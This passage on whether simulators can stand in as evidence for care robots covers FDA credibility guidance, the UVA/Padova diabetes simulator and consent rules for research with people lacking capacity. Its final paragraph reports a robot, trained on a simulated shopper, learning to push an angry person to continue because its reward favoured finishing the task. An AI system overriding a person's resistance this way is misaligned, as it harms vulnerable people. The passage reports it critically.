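In the United States, whether a robot is a medical device also depends on its intended use. If it is one, the manufacturer may submit simulation results to the FDA as part of the evidence. The agency's nonbinding guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), explains how to justify those results. It builds on V&V 40 (verification and validation), a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

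Verification checks whether the software solves its equations correctly, and validation checks whether the results match the real world. Before doing either, the manufacturer takes three steps, which the FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained in a webinar of the same title (2024):

1. State the question of interest. It should be a specific question about the real world. "Is the device safe?" is too broad.
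2. State the context of use, meaning what the simulator will calculate, and what other evidence will help to answer the question.
3. Assess the model risk, which combines the simulator's influence on the decision with the harm that a wrong decision could cause. The influence is high if simulation is the only evidence and lower if animal, laboratory or clinical data also count.

The manufacturer then plans what evidence to collect, based on the risk, and ideally discusses the plan with the FDA before collecting the evidence. Afterwards, it judges whether the results were good enough and writes a report. The guidance doesn't specify how accurate a simulator has to be, because that depends on the case.

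### Applying the method to a sleeve

Suppose a company wants to use a simulator as evidence about a dressing robot. A suitable question would be whether the force on the arm stays below the agreed limit when the robot pulls a specific gown onto a seated adult with a stiff elbow after a stroke, even if the sleeve catches. The simulator would calculate the highest force for many combinations of arm size, posture and elbow stiffness.

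The risk depends on what the company does with the answer. These ratings are examples:

| Use of the simulator | Influence | Harm if it is wrong | Suitable validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which arm positions to test first on a rig | Low | Wasted tests | A few force measurements with one gown |
| Helping to justify a trial with healthy volunteers, alongside rig tests | Medium | Bruises or a sore shoulder | Several gowns and arm shapes that the developers didn't use for tuning |
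| Replacing a trial with stroke survivors | High | Torn skin or a serious shoulder injury | Measurements from many stroke survivors, including what happens when they resist |

For the bottom row, collecting the validation data would require much the same trial that the simulator was meant to replace. The company could reuse that data for later versions of the robot only if people reacted to those versions as they had to the original.

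For verification, the company could halve the simulator's time step and rerun the same dressing task. If the highest force rises from 12 newtons to 16, the numerical error is too large for the simulation to show that the force stays under a 15-newton limit.

Validation requires data that the developers didn't use to build the simulator. Clegg and colleagues adjusted their simulated cloth until its forces resembled those from one real dressing. The FDA calls this calibration. It can support a simulator's credibility, but often only as a complement to validation. Pathmanathan also gives a scale for the number of samples in a laboratory test, from one, to several, to enough to be statistically relevant, and a single gown on a single robot arm is at the bottom.

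A simulator can be good enough to train a policy without providing any evidence that the policy is safe. The force units in Wang and colleagues' dressing simulator didn't correspond to newtons, so it couldn't be used to answer the company's question. It was still useful for training, because the researchers then tested the policy on real people.

The guidance also leaves out much of a simulated person. It covers models based on physics or known mechanisms, such as models of cloth, joints and soft tissue. The FDA excludes statistical and machine-learning models, so the guidance doesn't cover a language model playing a patient. A transition table filled in by guesswork, like the one for the simulated shopper with dementia, isn't based on physics either. A draft FDA framework from January 2025 covers AI models and begins with the same three steps, but it concerns drugs. Developers of a prompting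 robot could use the method, but they would have to decide for themselves what counts as validation of a simulated person's anger.

### The simulated patients that replaced animals

In 2008, the FDA accepted a set of simulated patients for testing automatic insulin controllers. People with type 1 diabetes don't produce enough insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An artificial pancreas measures their glucose with a sensor, and its control software calculates how much insulin a pump should deliver. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can be fatal.

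*In Silico Preclinical Trials* (Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues, 2009) describes the simulator, which the University of Virginia (UVA) and the University of Padova developed. It contains 300 virtual patients: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Equations describe how glucose and insulin move through the body, and 26 adjustable numbers distinguish one patient from another. The simulator also reproduces the errors of real glucose sensors and the delay before injected insulin reaches the blood.

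In January 2008, the FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal trials of these controllers. Three months later, it approved a human trial whose safety case was based entirely on simulation. Kovatchev and colleagues nevertheless call simulation "only a prerequisite to, but not a substitute for, clinical trials", and add that the FDA had accepted it only for certain preclinical experiments.

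The simulator could test failures that nobody would try on a real patient. In one scenario, the pump emptied its whole reservoir at top speed. In a virtual patient who was very sensitive to insulin, glucose took 37.5 minutes to fall from 110 to 70 milligrams per decilitre, the usual threshold for hypoglycaemia.

The virtual patients were less closely based on real patients than their number suggests. According to Visentin (2016), in *In Silico Testing of Artificial Pancreas and New Type 1 Diabetes Treatments*, the model came from data on 204 healthy people. Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) report in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* that, to turn these data into patients, the developers assumed that adults with diabetes vary as much as healthy adults do, and changed some of the averages, for example by raising the amount of glucose the body produces. They then changed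 the averages again to create adolescents and children, so the virtual children depended on two sets of assumptions added to the original measurements.

Kovatchev and colleagues compared the simulator with clinical data. The simulator reproduced the range of insulin responses among people with diabetes, glucose recordings from children, and episodes of low glucose that doctors had deliberately caused in adults. Its simulated sensor errors also matched those of 56 sensors worn by 28 patients.

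In the human trial, reported in *Multinational study of subcutaneous model-predictive closed-loop control in type 1 diabetes mellitus* (Cobelli, Maran and colleagues, 2010), 20 adults spent two 22-hour sessions in a clinic. In one session they chose their own insulin doses under a doctor's supervision, and in the other the software set the doses for 14.5 hours. Episodes of hypoglycaemia at night fell from 23 to 5 with the software. Designing and testing the system and getting approval for the trial had taken less than six months, whereas the researchers say animal trials would have taken years.

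Later trials found that hypoglycaemia was much more frequent in real patients than in virtual ones (*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces*, 2014). The simulator had underestimated the most important harm in this treatment. Its developers corrected it in 2013, partly by making insulin act more strongly when glucose is already low. They also added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose. The new version matched the frequency of hypoglycaemia in 24 patients after 96 meals.

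The simulator still covered only single meals. Visentin found that a person's sensitivity to insulin changes during the day, and added this variation so that developers could simulate a month of treatment. But people use an artificial pancreas for years. *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes* later compared one with an ordinary sensor and pump, and patients using the artificial pancreas spent more time in the target glucose range. Simulation had helped developers reach human trials sooner, but they needed those trials to find the simulator's errors.

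### Would a simulated care recipient qualify?

The physical part of a care simulator comes closest to meeting the conditions that made the diabetes simulator acceptable. Known equations describe cloth and joints, and instruments can measure force as they measure glucose. But the data are limited, since RCareWorld has six avatars based on particular people and most dressing simulators have none. An effort comparable to the diabetes simulator would be expensive but feasible. Developers would measure the range of motion, stiffness and skin of a few hundred patients, then check the simulated forces against measurements from people whose data they hadn't used.

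A simulated person's reactions are much further from qualifying. Insulin lowers glucose regardless of how the patient feels about the pump, but a care recipient may pull away because the robot was rough yesterday. No accepted equations describe such reactions. Nobody has recorded how a few hundred people with dementia respond to a robot's prompts, and their responses might change as they get used to the robot.

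A lifting robot's errors also leave less time to intervene than an insulin controller's. Even in the pump failure, an alarm and a sugary drink could help within half an hour. If a robot drops someone, they hit the floor before anyone can step in. A lifting trial therefore can't rely on medical staff to correct mistakes that the simulator missed, as the first human trial of the insulin controller could.

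Finally, care robots usually have no animal trials to replace. The nearest equivalents are tests on rigs and mannequins, which are already fairly cheap and don't harm anyone. A well-validated simulator could reasonably replace some of these tests, especially when a company changes one part of a robot and would otherwise have to repeat hundreds of them. The diabetes case does not support skipping trials with patients.

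### Research with people who can't consent

Some of those patients will lack the capacity to consent. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, requires permission from their legal representatives. If the research is unlikely to benefit the participants, it must aim to help the group they belong to, carry only minimal risk and burden, and be impossible to do with people who can consent. A first test of whether a robot can pull a sleeve onto someone's arm would not meet the last condition, because stroke survivors who can consent could take part instead. A test of whether people with advanced dementia understand the robot's prompts could meet it.

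The law in England and Wales is similar. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an ethics committee must approve the study, and the research must relate to the condition that impairs the person's capacity or to its treatment. Researchers must also seek advice from a consultee, usually a relative or friend. The EU's medical device rules are stricter about benefit. A trial with people who lack capacity needs scientific grounds for expecting a direct benefit to them that outweighs the risks and burdens, which would be hard to show for an early prototype.

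US federal rules allow a legally authorised representative to consent on a participant's behalf, and state law largely determines who that is. Ethics boards must add safeguards for people with impaired decision-making, but the federal rules have no detailed section on this group like the one for children. The FDA must also approve a trial in advance if the device poses a significant risk.

Even with a representative's permission, researchers in England and Wales generally can't do anything the participant appears to object to, for instance by resisting, and must withdraw anyone who indicates a wish to stop. Someone who knows the participant well should therefore watch each session and have the power to end it, because an unfamiliar researcher may miss a small sign of distress.

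This rule conflicts with the way some care robots learn. The robot trained with the simulated shopper, for example, learned to encourage an angry person to continue. In a real study, anger may be the person's only way to refuse, so the robot has to stop and call someone when a person repeatedly resists. Its designers can't leave that decision to a reward that favours finishing the task.
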